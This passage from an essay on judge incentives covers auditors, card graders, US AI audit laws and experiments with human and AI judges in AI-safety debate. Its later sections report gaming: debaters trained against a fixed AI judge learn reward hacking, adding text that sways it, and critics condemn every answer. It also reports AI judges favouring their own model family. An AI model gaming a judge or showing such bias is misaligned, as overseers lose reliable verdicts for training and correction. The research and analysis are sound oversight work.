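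An AI developer with many customer disputes would have the same advantage as a brokerage firm. The danger is smaller when a developer hires judges to supervise debates in training, because both debaters are the developer's own systems, neither chooses the judge, and the developer wants to know which one is right.

### Where a good name is enough

The evidence from online sellers is more encouraging. In *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026), Kido and Ohtsubo analysed 960,029 eBay listings of Pokémon trading cards. A card's value depends on its condition, which a buyer can't verify from the listing. Sellers paid a professional to grade the card in 4% of listings, graded it themselves for free in 33% and made no claim about its condition in the rest.

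Sellers with better feedback from past buyers were more likely to grade their own cards and less likely to pay a grader. They could also charge more for their self-graded cards, which suggests that buyers put some trust in their claims. Professional grading was more common for expensive cards, and sellers with better reputations switched to it at higher card prices.

Kido and Ohtsubo explain the pattern with a short model. A good card is worth V and a bad one is worth nothing. If a fraction π of cards are good, a card without any claim sells for πV. A seller who falsely calls a bad card good gets V instead, but angry buyers then damage his reputation ρ, which costs him φρ in future business. He stays honest when

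(1 − π)V < φρ.

This is a version of the honesty condition for judges. In the paper's example, π is 0.3 and φ is 0.5. Buyers can trust a seller with a perfect reputation (ρ = 1) on cards worth up to 0.71 in the model's units, but a seller with half that reputation only up to 0.36. Buyers should discount the seller's word on cards worth more than these limits, and if a card is valuable enough, a good seller does better to pay for grading.

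So reputation works in this market up to a certain price, but under favorable conditions. The buyer soon has the card in hand, is the person a lie would hurt, and can leave feedback that every later buyer sees. The model even assumes that buyers catch every lie. Few clients of a judge in an AI dispute would have these advantages.

Kido and Ohtsubo observed prices and sellers' choices but not the condition of the cards, so they can't say how often a reputable seller's grade was accurate. Sellers with good reputations may also differ from other sellers in ways that affect prices. The model implies that a seller's reputation shouldn't affect the price of a professionally graded card, but sellers with better reputations charged less for those cards relative to the market price.

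More importantly for judges, the reputation belongs to the seller, who vouches for his own goods. The grader is the one who resembles a paid judge, because she rules on someone else's claim for a fee. Kido and Ohtsubo assume that she is honest and that a bad card can't get a certificate.

There is some reason to believe that reputation keeps a card-grading company honest. The largest one grades nearly 20 million cards a year and could lose much of that business in a scandal, so an ordinary bribe wouldn't be worth the risk. But the employee who grades a card risks only her own job. A single card in certified top condition sold at auction for $16.5 million in 2026, and a false grade on a card like that might be worth more than an ordinary employee would earn in a lifetime. Audit firms and companies that employ judges for AI disputes would have the same weakness.

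### Who checks the AI developers?

In 2026, American lawmakers began giving hired assessors a formal role in checking AI developers. These assessors examine whether a developer has done what it claims to do about safety, and don't usually judge whether a particular answer from an AI system is right. Their situation has much in common with that of Gujarat's auditors.

| | Who chooses the assessor? | Who pays? | Who checks the assessor's work? |
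|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory | The regulator, mostly as a formality |
| Gujarat, new rules | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Nobody routinely, though the state gets a redacted report |
| California, AB 1405 | The developer, from a state registry | The developer | A state agency, if it investigates a suspected violation |
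| White House accord | The developer | The developer | The developer's own board receives the reports |

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed version of the bill from before the signing, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the bill's safety and disclosure rules, including whether it follows its own safety framework.

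The developer may pay the auditor, but whether and how much it pays can't depend on the results, so it can't offer more money for a favourable report. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer also chooses next year's auditor, and so few companies are large enough to need an audit that an auditor would struggle to replace a lost client.

Suppose an auditor has four such clients, each worth the same in future profit. If she gives one of them a false pass, there is a 5% chance that she will be found out and lose all four. Her expected loss is 4 × 5% = 20% of what one client is worth, so honesty pays only if the chance that a developer will drop her over an unfavourable report is less than one in five. This calculation favours reputation by assuming that the other three developers would leave an auditor who was known to be lenient, whereas in Gujarat leniency attracted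 clients.

The bill does make a false pass more likely to be discovered. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of learning of them, and it protects employees who report violations. The lead auditor must sign the audit report, which has to describe her methods and any conflicts of interest. But the developer can restrict her note-taking and stop her from removing documents, and it can redact the report before publishing it and sending a copy to the state. These restrictions may protect real secrets, but they make it hard for anyone else to repeat her work.

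The bill has no equivalent of Gujarat's repeat visits. Its civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, fall on the developer, not a careless auditor. These penalties give a developer some reason to want its failings found, but it would probably prefer to find them privately before an auditor puts them in a report that goes to the attorney general.

California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, concentrates on the auditors. According to the legislature's digest, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency must set up a public registry by 2029, and only auditors on it will be able to sell the audits that the law covers. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general.

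The law gives an auditor more to lose, because removal would end all her covered work in California, not just her work for one client. It may do less to increase the chance of detection if the agency relies on complaints. A developer won't complain about an undeserved pass, just as Knuteson's answerer wouldn't complain about a false report that she was right. The final bill also dropped an earlier version's ban on auditors taking a job with a company within 12 months after auditing it. The digest of the enacted version mentions such a ban only for the duration of the audit.

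California doesn't require developers to have an audit. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), a companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary tier of state-credentialed auditors, and an audit can help a developer reduce its legal liability. A developer that buys an audit for that reason gains little from an unfavourable one. Governor Gavin Newsom has since ordered the state to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year, and his order raises the possibility of placing credentialed auditors on site at frontier AI companies.

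On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agrees to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.

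On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that each company would hire its auditor by the end of 2026 and that its board committee would aim to meet by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In some respects this arrangement is weaker than Gujarat's old system, where auditors needed a certificate and had to send their reports to a regulator.

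Under all of these schemes, developers still choose their assessors. American companies likewise choose their financial auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body to decide who may audit public companies and to investigate and fine auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but that proposal failed. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

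Some of the people who sell these assessments want stricter rules for themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and a technology auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless competitors. Both authors have a commercial interest, since strict rules could keep cheaper rivals out. But the problem they describe did occur in Gujarat, where competition pushed the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements.

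## What do debate experiments show about paid human judges?

More than a thousand people, most of them recruited online, have judged debates in experiments. The results show how often judges reach the right answer when they try to, but much less about whether a judge on a fixed fee would try, because the researchers chose questions whose answers they already knew and could check every verdict.

### Bonuses for right answers

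An early experiment used questions about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, recruited 194 judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each judge had 90 seconds to look through a story and choose between two answers. In some rounds, judges saw only the story. In others, they also saw quotations that a careful reader had picked out, sometimes with a short argument for each answer.

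Judges earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each correct answer, and they found out immediately whether they were right. The quotations made judges more accurate but the arguments didn't, and judges did best with the quotations alone. Practice raised accuracy slightly, by about four percentage points between a judge's first ten questions and her last ten.

Parrish and colleagues combined low basic pay with a generous bonus to discourage guessing, but a judge could still earn more per hour by guessing quickly. A judge who is right 65% of the time makes 15 + 0.65 × 40 = 41 cents per question on average, while one who guesses at random makes 35. If the careful judge takes 90 seconds per question and the guesser takes 30, the careful judge earns $16.40 an hour and the guesser earns $42. The researchers also used attention checks, which a pure guesser would presumably have failed. So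 even judges whose pay depends on accuracy may need monitoring if the bonus doesn't make up for the time that careful reading takes.

In a second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 32 judges through the freelancing site Upwork and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. They added a rebuttal to each argument, allowed up to five minutes per judgment and let judges abstain. Judges who read the arguments and rebuttals gave the right answer 72% of the time and a wrong one 21%. Judges who saw only the story and quotations did slightly better, at 75% and 17%, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

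### An hourly wage and a leaderboard

Debate helped in the experiments reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where the judge had to answer a question about a story she couldn't read. Two debaters who had read it argued for different answers and supported their claims with short quotations. The judge could question them and decided when to stop. An average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story.

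The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. All were employees of New York University, including 12 students from its debate team and six members of the research team. They earned an hourly wage whatever their score. The researchers ranked the judges on a leaderboard, asked them to maximize their average score, and showed them the right answer after each session.

A judge finished by stating how likely she thought each answer was. Her score was

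S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability she gave to the right answer and t is the number of times she had asked for another round. The best possible score is zero. Apart from the charge for extra rounds, a judge who finishes at even odds scores −1. One who gives the right answer a probability of 90% scores −0.15, and one who gives it only 10% scores −3.32.

This rule rewards a judge for reporting exactly how sure she is. Suppose she is 80% sure of an answer. If she says so, she expects to score

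0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2) = −0.72.

If she claims to be 99% sure, her expected score falls to −1.34, because she is wrong one time in five and would lose 6.64 points each time.

The judge can use the same calculation to decide whether to ask for another round. Suppose she is 80% sure and thinks one more round is equally likely to leave her 95% or 65% sure. Before the deduction for the round, her expected score would be −0.29 in the first case and −0.93 in the second, an average of −0.61. The round therefore improves her expected score by 0.11 and the deduction lowers it by 0.05, so she should ask for it. If she expects the round to leave her either 90% or 70% sure, the improvement is slightly less than 0.05 and she should stop. Once she is more than about 99.4% sure, even a round certain to reveal the answer would improve her expected score by less than the deduction.

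When people argued, judges reached the right verdict in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer convinced the judge in 40% of their sessions. When an AI model argued instead, accuracy was about the same in debate (78%) and consultancy (80%).

A typical round of debate between people improved the judge's score by 0.09, nearly twice the penalty for each round. A round of consultancy with a person improved it by only 0.01, yet judges continued for four rounds on average. Their average final score was −1.24, lower than the −1 they would have received for stating even odds at the start. These judges put in a lot of effort, but it did little to improve their judgments.

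Their pay resembles a judge's fixed fee because it didn't depend on the verdict. But they were paid by the hour, so they gained nothing by skimming, which would save time for a judge paid per case. The leaderboard did roughly what reputation is supposed to do, under ideal conditions, because the researchers always knew the right answer and could count every wrong verdict against the judge who gave it. Since every judge was on the leaderboard, the results can't show how much it contributed, and the six judges from the research team had their own reasons to be careful.

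In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues also hid the source text from the judge, but used AI debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human judges in that study benefited substantially from debate, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results.

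### Two experiments from 2026

The judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* did much worse. Researchers at Brown University found them through Prolific, an online service for recruiting research participants. Each judge read one AI-written debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. Judges earned $4.50 for about 15 minutes' work, plus 50 cents if they named the culprit, a bonus the researchers had halved from a planned $1 to save money. The researchers gave judges feedback on a practice debate but never told them whether their verdict in the real one was right.

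Of the 369 judges in the final analysis, 190 (51%) named the culprit, about what would be expected by chance. In most of the debates, the researchers had changed how one side presented its case to try to exploit common weaknesses in judgment. These changes moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, whether or not it was right. But only 51% of the 72 verdicts on unaltered debates were correct too.

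Speaking order had a larger effect. Judges named the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing him spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Even the judges who said they were most confident were right less than half the time.

The figure was low partly because the task was unusually hard. For each story, the researchers picked the innocent suspect whom readers most often blamed. The judges saw only six short speeches and couldn't question either side or ask for another round.

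Carro and colleagues had better results with 507 judges, also from Prolific. Their debates concerned little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. In the main condition, 92 people gave a verdict before and after reading a debate between two copies of an AI model. Their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, with nineteen judges changing from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Among the 80 judges in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51% to 49%, although average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

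The improvement of 16 percentage points is less impressive than it looks, because the judges in the debate condition started below chance. Their accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debate had left them all guessing. They finished with 53 correct verdicts, compared with about 46 expected from guessing.

Average pay in this study ranged from £10.40 to £19.63 an hour, depending on the condition. Carro and colleagues mention raising pay to get people to join group sessions on time, and some additional bonuses, but they don't mention rewarding correct verdicts or telling judges the right answer afterwards. Their judges therefore came closer to working for a fixed fee than judges who earned a bonus for accuracy, and most of them evidently read the debates.

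### Has any experiment changed what judges earn?

Parrish and colleagues changed the judges' incentives partway through their two-turn experiment. At first, a judge did best to abstain unless she was at least 60% sure. The judges were more confident than expected, so the researchers raised the threshold to 75% and reminded the judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong. The table gives the results for judges who had read both the arguments and the rebuttals.

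| Best strategy for the judge | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain if less than 60% sure | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Abstain if less than 75% sure | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

The new incentives removed more than a third of the wrong answers, but also just as many right ones. Judges clearly became more cautious, but it is much less clear that they became better at judging, because the rise from 78% to 83% could easily be chance. The researchers also changed the incentives for everyone at once instead of randomly assigning judges to the two rules, so practice may have contributed.

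Greater caution could still be useful in AI training, where a wrong verdict may do more harm than no verdict. But a judge who is paid the same whether or not she reaches a verdict could abstain every time without reading anything. A client who lets judges abstain would need some way to tell honest uncertainty from laziness.

The other four experiments whose pay is described above did not deliberately vary it, and none of the five compared a fixed fee with a reward for accuracy. In the study by Carro and colleagues, average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the main debate condition. We can learn little from this difference about the effect of money, because the two groups did different tasks, and if people receive a set amount for a session, those who take longer earn less per hour.

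### Paying for accuracy requires knowing the answer

The researchers who rewarded right answers could do so only because they knew the answers, and a client who needs a judge usually doesn't. These experiments measure how well people judge when they have a reason to try, or when researchers have removed those who obviously didn't. They don't show whether a judge on a fixed fee would stay careful if nobody knew the answer. They show still less about corruption, because nobody offered the judges a bribe. The people who wrote arguments for Parrish and colleagues did have a motive to corrupt a judge, since they earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. But they could reach the judge only through a few hundred characters of text that the researchers could also read.

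The Brown study offers a little evidence about reputation. It accepted only people with a 100% approval rate on Prolific, meaning no previous client had rejected their work. Of the 400 who finished, the researchers excluded 29 for reading the debate at more than 400 words a minute and another two who couldn't say what the story was about. Some of the 29 may simply read fast. But the researchers had approved all 400 submissions, so anyone who did skim kept a perfect record. Approval on a site like this mostly shows that a person finished the work acceptably, and it can't show much more when the client doesn't know the right answer.

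Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507 in the analysis. They excluded those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and removed some others at random to balance the groups. Excluding inattentive or hurried judges makes sense in a study of whether debate helps attentive ones, but those judges are the main worry for a client who pays a fixed fee.

A more direct test would randomly assign judges to receive either a fixed fee or a reward for accuracy and compare their verdicts. It could then have clients decide whom to rehire after learning the right answer in only some cases, such as one in twenty or one in two. The researchers would know all the answers, but the judges would be about as unsure as a hired judge whether anyone will notice a mistake.

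### How much error could better incentives remove?

The best evidence comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, which examined each wrong verdict. In 38% of the wrong verdicts on debates, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 33%, the judge had stopped too soon, either after a single round or immediately after changing her mind. More effort from the judge might have prevented both kinds of error.

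A wrong verdict could have several causes, so the two faults together account for between 38% and 71% of the errors. If better incentives removed all of those errors, accuracy would rise from 84% to at least 90%. The researchers estimated a ceiling of 92.5% because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful answers, so accuracy probably couldn't go much higher than that.

That estimate is generous about how much incentives would help. The judges already knew that the researchers would score and rank them, and they still missed clear arguments. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to make good use of important evidence, and the judge, who couldn't read the story, had little chance of finding it herself. In 29%, the dishonest debater had exploited one of the judge's mistaken intuitions. A rule might also prevent some errors more cheaply than extra pay. The researchers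 suggest making judges wait at least one more round after the first, or after changing their minds.

Choosing better judges might achieve as much as motivating the existing ones. The top half of the judges were each right in at least 90% of their debates, and the best two made no mistakes in a combined 36 debates. Luck probably helped, since some judges heard only a few debates. But the researchers could identify the best judges because they knew the answers, as Parrish and colleagues could when they kept the better half of their pilot group.

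The effect of a larger reward in the detective debates is harder to judge. A judge who raised her chance of being right by ten percentage points would have earned an extra five cents on average, as much as the study's basic rate paid her for ten seconds. A larger bonus might therefore have produced better verdicts. But some judges' explanations suggest that they tried and focused on the wrong things. In a story about a stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 judges who relied mainly on physical evidence named the thief, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. Relying on physical evidence gave no such advantage in the easiest story, so it may not help in general.

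Existing beliefs are another source of error that pay may not correct. Carro and colleagues asked people at the start what they believed about the general subject, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. Among those who began with a false belief, debate raised accuracy on the specific claim from 20% to 44%, so most of them still gave the wrong verdict. Accuracy rose from 62% to 70% among those who began with a true belief.

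Honest errors also make a careful judge harder to tell from a careless one. Suppose a client wants to distinguish a careful judge from one who tosses a coin, and collects verdicts until the expected gap between the careful judge's record and 50% is twice the typical random variation. She needs fewer than ten verdicts if the careful judge is right 84% of the time, about 170 at 58%, and about 4,500 at 51%, the judges' accuracy in the detective debates. These figures assume she learns the right answer in every case. If she learns it in only one case in twenty, she needs twenty times as many verdicts, or about 3,500 for a judge who is right 58% of the time.

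## Does reputation work when the judge is an AI model?

Hired people can't supply most of the verdicts that AI training needs. Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind explain in the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so fast human judgments are impractical. They expect current AI models to judge the training of the next ones, while people design the rules and audit the results. But a model has no income or career, so it's unclear how the prospect of future work could keep it honest.

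### Who has something to lose?

When the judge is a model, the company that runs it collects the fee and pays for the computing. The model gains nothing by skipping the work, but the company might. A company that charges a flat price per verdict saves money when the model generates fewer tokens, while one that charges by the token earns more when the model generates more.

A model usually starts each case with no memory of earlier ones, and its verdicts affect it only if a developer uses them in training. Training might give a model something like a tendency to act in ways that get it used again. But that tendency could lead it to tell its users what they want to hear, as Gujarat's auditors did with factories.

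The company has much more at stake. Suppose it makes a tenth of a cent on each verdict and sells a billion verdicts a year. At a discount rate of 5%, that business is worth $20 million. By the honesty condition, even a one-in-twenty chance of detection would then deter any bribe below $1 million, which is more than anyone would pay to win a routine dispute.

A large company is more likely to be tempted to help its own products. If it sells both the judge and some of the models being judged, a slight bias towards its own models could bring in sales from many customers without making any single verdict look corrupt. The bias could arise by accident, and the company could benefit just by being slow to remove it.

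Some model judges have no company behind them that would lose business over bad verdicts. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its publisher may earn nothing from the verdicts. A developer that uses its own model as a judge in its own training also has no outside client to lose, although it has its own reasons to want accurate verdicts.

A lasting identity is also harder to establish for an AI agent. Its reputation score would belong to an account, and the operator could put a cheaper model behind that account or open a hundred new accounts that all run the same model. Making new accounts expensive would help, as it would with human judges. But the score would affect the model only if somebody used it to choose or train the model, and a model trained to raise its score might learn to please whoever gives the ratings.

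### Training, instructions and selection

A developer can change a model judge directly, which no client can do to a human judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that GPT-4-Turbo, without further training, agreed with a consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was assigned the right answer only half the time. They then trained the judge on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments, which made its verdicts more accurate and its stated confidence more reliable.

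Instructions can matter even more. Carro and colleagues, whose human judges benefited from debate, also gave the same debates to AI judges. In some tests they told the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to hold a true or a false general belief about the subject. Before the debate, it answered 91% of the specific questions correctly with the true belief and 13% with the false one. After the debate, the figures were 93% and 8%. The instructions therefore affected the verdicts far more than the debate did, and whoever wrote them could have swayed the judge without bribing anyone.

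Developers can also compare judges on questions with known answers and keep the best. This resembles hiring by reputation, except that the models aren't told they are being compared and the losers can't respond by improving. The winner's score also tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose a developer tries 20 judges on 200 questions, and each judge has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 85% by luck alone, but its expected score on new questions is still 80%.

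### Which model judges check the arguments?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and defended it. In debates, another copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. The weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The experiment involved no training of the models.

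Three judges, Qwen3.5-35B, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5, scored 7 to 16 points higher on macro-F1 with debate than with consultancy. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to how well a judge handles right answers and wrong ones. The other two judges, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B, showed no clear change.

Reviewers then read samples of the judges' reasoning. When the gpt-oss judge heard only from the proposer, it had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic present, that share fell to 16–31%, because the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The three judges that benefited from debate did their own checking in 78–100% of cases.

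The two weaker judges behaved like careless people, even though they saved nothing by it. Paying them more or threatening to stop using them would presumably have made no difference, but changing the model or its instructions might have. The critics in those two pairs were also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, so even a diligent judge would have gained little from listening to them. With only five pairs, the experiment can't separate these two explanations, or rule out that the better judges were just more capable. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that adds a mathematics test, says that debate helps judges above a certain level of capability.

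The three judges that improved accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their rate of rejecting right answers stayed roughly the same. This addresses an objection from a commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, who argued that a judge could raise its score merely by saying "yes" less often. If half the answers are right, a judge that accepts 90% of all answers at random gets a macro-F1 of about 40, and one that accepts half at random gets 50. But a judge that improved its score this way would also reject more right answers.

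The results from Carro and colleagues are less encouraging. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct statement from a pair before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, without any instruction about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Larger than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
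| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had little room to help, and they are a poor stand-in for an overseer who can't answer the question alone. The result for Gemma, the smallest judge in the table, is more worrying, because its accuracy fell from nearly three-quarters to no better than chance once it was given the arguments.

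### Training debaters against a fixed judge

Those experiments used debaters without training them further. When a developer trains a model on a judge's verdicts, the model can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of answering correctly, which researchers call reward hacking.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured this on competition mathematics. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on another model's verdicts. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge ruled on each answer eight times, and the answerer's reward was the share of rulings in its favour. The researchers knew the right answers but kept them out of the training, so they could track how the judge's reliability changed.

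Without an opponent, the answerer's reward kept rising while its accuracy rose and then fell. It had learned to add text aimed at influencing the judge, and the judge accepted more and more wrong answers. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Having the judge rule eight times didn't prevent this, because all eight rulings came from the same model with the same weaknesses.

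The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic. The answerer's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained on the right answers directly. The two-point gain from adding a critic is small, and Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate how certain it is. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

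The critic worked only with a word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, whether or not the answer was right. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they might also keep a critic from explaining a subtle error.

The critics' instructions had little lasting effect. Some critics were told to confirm correct answers and others to argue against every answer as strongly as they could. Both groups were rewarded whenever the judge rejected the answer, and both ended up raising petty objections and rarely conceding. Reward also overrode the answerer's instructions, but with a better outcome. When the researchers told the answerer to give wrong answers, it learned in training to ignore that instruction and solve the problems, because correct answers won more often.

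The judge's reliability fell much faster when the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its rulings to fewer than 50 words. Letting the answerer reply to the critic made up for some of the loss. A company that cut its computing costs by making a judge reason less could therefore seriously damage a client's training run, even if the judge still did well on ordinary test questions.

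A second group had a worse result. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B debaters on easier mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In their longer debates, the judge's agreement with the truth dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps. The critic had learned to condemn every answer harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. A stronger judge got worse in the same way, but more slowly.

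Even so, the answers kept getting better. Apparently the judge was still slightly more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one, even though it would probably reject the correct one. A client who paid for its verdicts would have been badly served, but the result suggests that a judge can become quite unreliable and still be useful for training, as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. This was a single training run, so the result may not hold up.

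Arnesen and colleagues found the opposite in 2024. After they trained debaters to argue about stories the judge couldn't read, the judge became four percentage points more accurate, while training consultants brought no such improvement. Their debaters were much weaker models and had to support their claims with quotations, which may have made manipulation harder.

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) found a result consistent with Kenton's without training a model. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, they generated up to 20 answers to a programming question and kept the one that did best with the judge. Choosing from more answers made the chosen answer more likely to be accepted by the judge but less likely to be correct. Adding a critic removed this effect. The test used only ten questions.

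Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough training against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something else in the process prevents it. If they are right, a good reputation gives little protection. A human judge who heard the same trick a thousand times might grow suspicious and fear for her job, but a fixed model can't do either. The developer can replace the model, but only after noticing the problem, and by then the answerer has already learned from the bad verdicts.

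### When a test record misleads

The judge in Kenton's experiment was the same model throughout training, so it would have had the same test score at the end as at the beginning. But the answers it had to judge changed. A test record shows how a judge handles the cases in the test, and debaters trained to win will produce cases that the test didn't contain.

The record can also go out of date when the judge changes, and a company may update a model without changing its name. The results above give little reason to assume that a new version will behave like the old one. GPT-5.2 benefited from debate, for instance, while the older GPT-4o did not. Changing the instructions can also matter, as Qwen3.5-35B gained 14 points from debate with one set of instructions but only 7 with a simpler set. A client can reduce this problem by requiring a fixed version, but a fixed version is also easier to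 train against.

One advantage of model judges is that they are easy to test. A client can give a model the same case twice with the two sides in the opposite order, and it won't remember the first hearing. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on four families of open-weight models, and the judges named a different winner 55% of the time. A human judge would be embarrassed to reverse herself that often, but few clients could detect it.

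### Favouring related models

Awuni and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether judges favour answers from their own model family. A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so the researchers compared how different judges scored the same family's answers. In head-to-head comparisons, the Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62% of the available points, and the other three judges gave them 54%. All four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

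*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and, unlike that study, had judges rate their own answers. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who wrote them. On average, a judge put its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight models favoured themselves, including some whose answers ranked among the worst.

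Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the family preference, so hiding the names doesn't solve the problem. Familiarity may be the cause. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict the wording of their relatives' answers much better than the wording of other answers, and controlling for this shrank the preference by 61%. This correlation doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

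Other studies differ on whether AI judges favour models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges did, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge and a Llama judge slightly favoured their own families, while a Qwen judge was slightly harder on its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no reliable preference. A client would have to test for this bias with the specific judge and task.

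This bias matters most when a judge compares models from different companies, and a company might profit from leaving it uncorrected. According to a review that Ansari and colleagues cite, OpenAI's models are the most common judges in studies that test medical AI. In a debate between two copies of one model, the judge is equally related to both sides, so family preference can't favour either.

Shared mistakes are a problem in both settings. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a judge's record shows that it misses 20% of the errors unrelated models make. We would expect it to accept 20 of the wrong answers. But if half of the model's errors come from false beliefs that the judge shares, the judge will accept all 50 of those and miss another 10, making 60. A critic from the same family might miss the shared errors too. In all five pairs in *Debate Helps Weak Judges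 Reward Stronger Models*, the judge, answerer and critic came from the same developer. Debate still helped in three of the five pairs, so critics can find errors that a related judge misses. But the experiment doesn't show how many errors the judge, answerer and critic all missed.

Using several different models as judges should help, and some evidence suggests that it does. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate before giving their final answers. When the panel mixed models from several companies, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. When all seven judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, though that drop could be chance. In panels of identical models, judges who started in a correct minority gave up the right answer more often than judges who started in a mistaken minority adopted it. The judges in the mixed panels also had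 different assigned personalities, so the variety of models may not explain all of the improvement.

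## What can be added where reputation is too weak?

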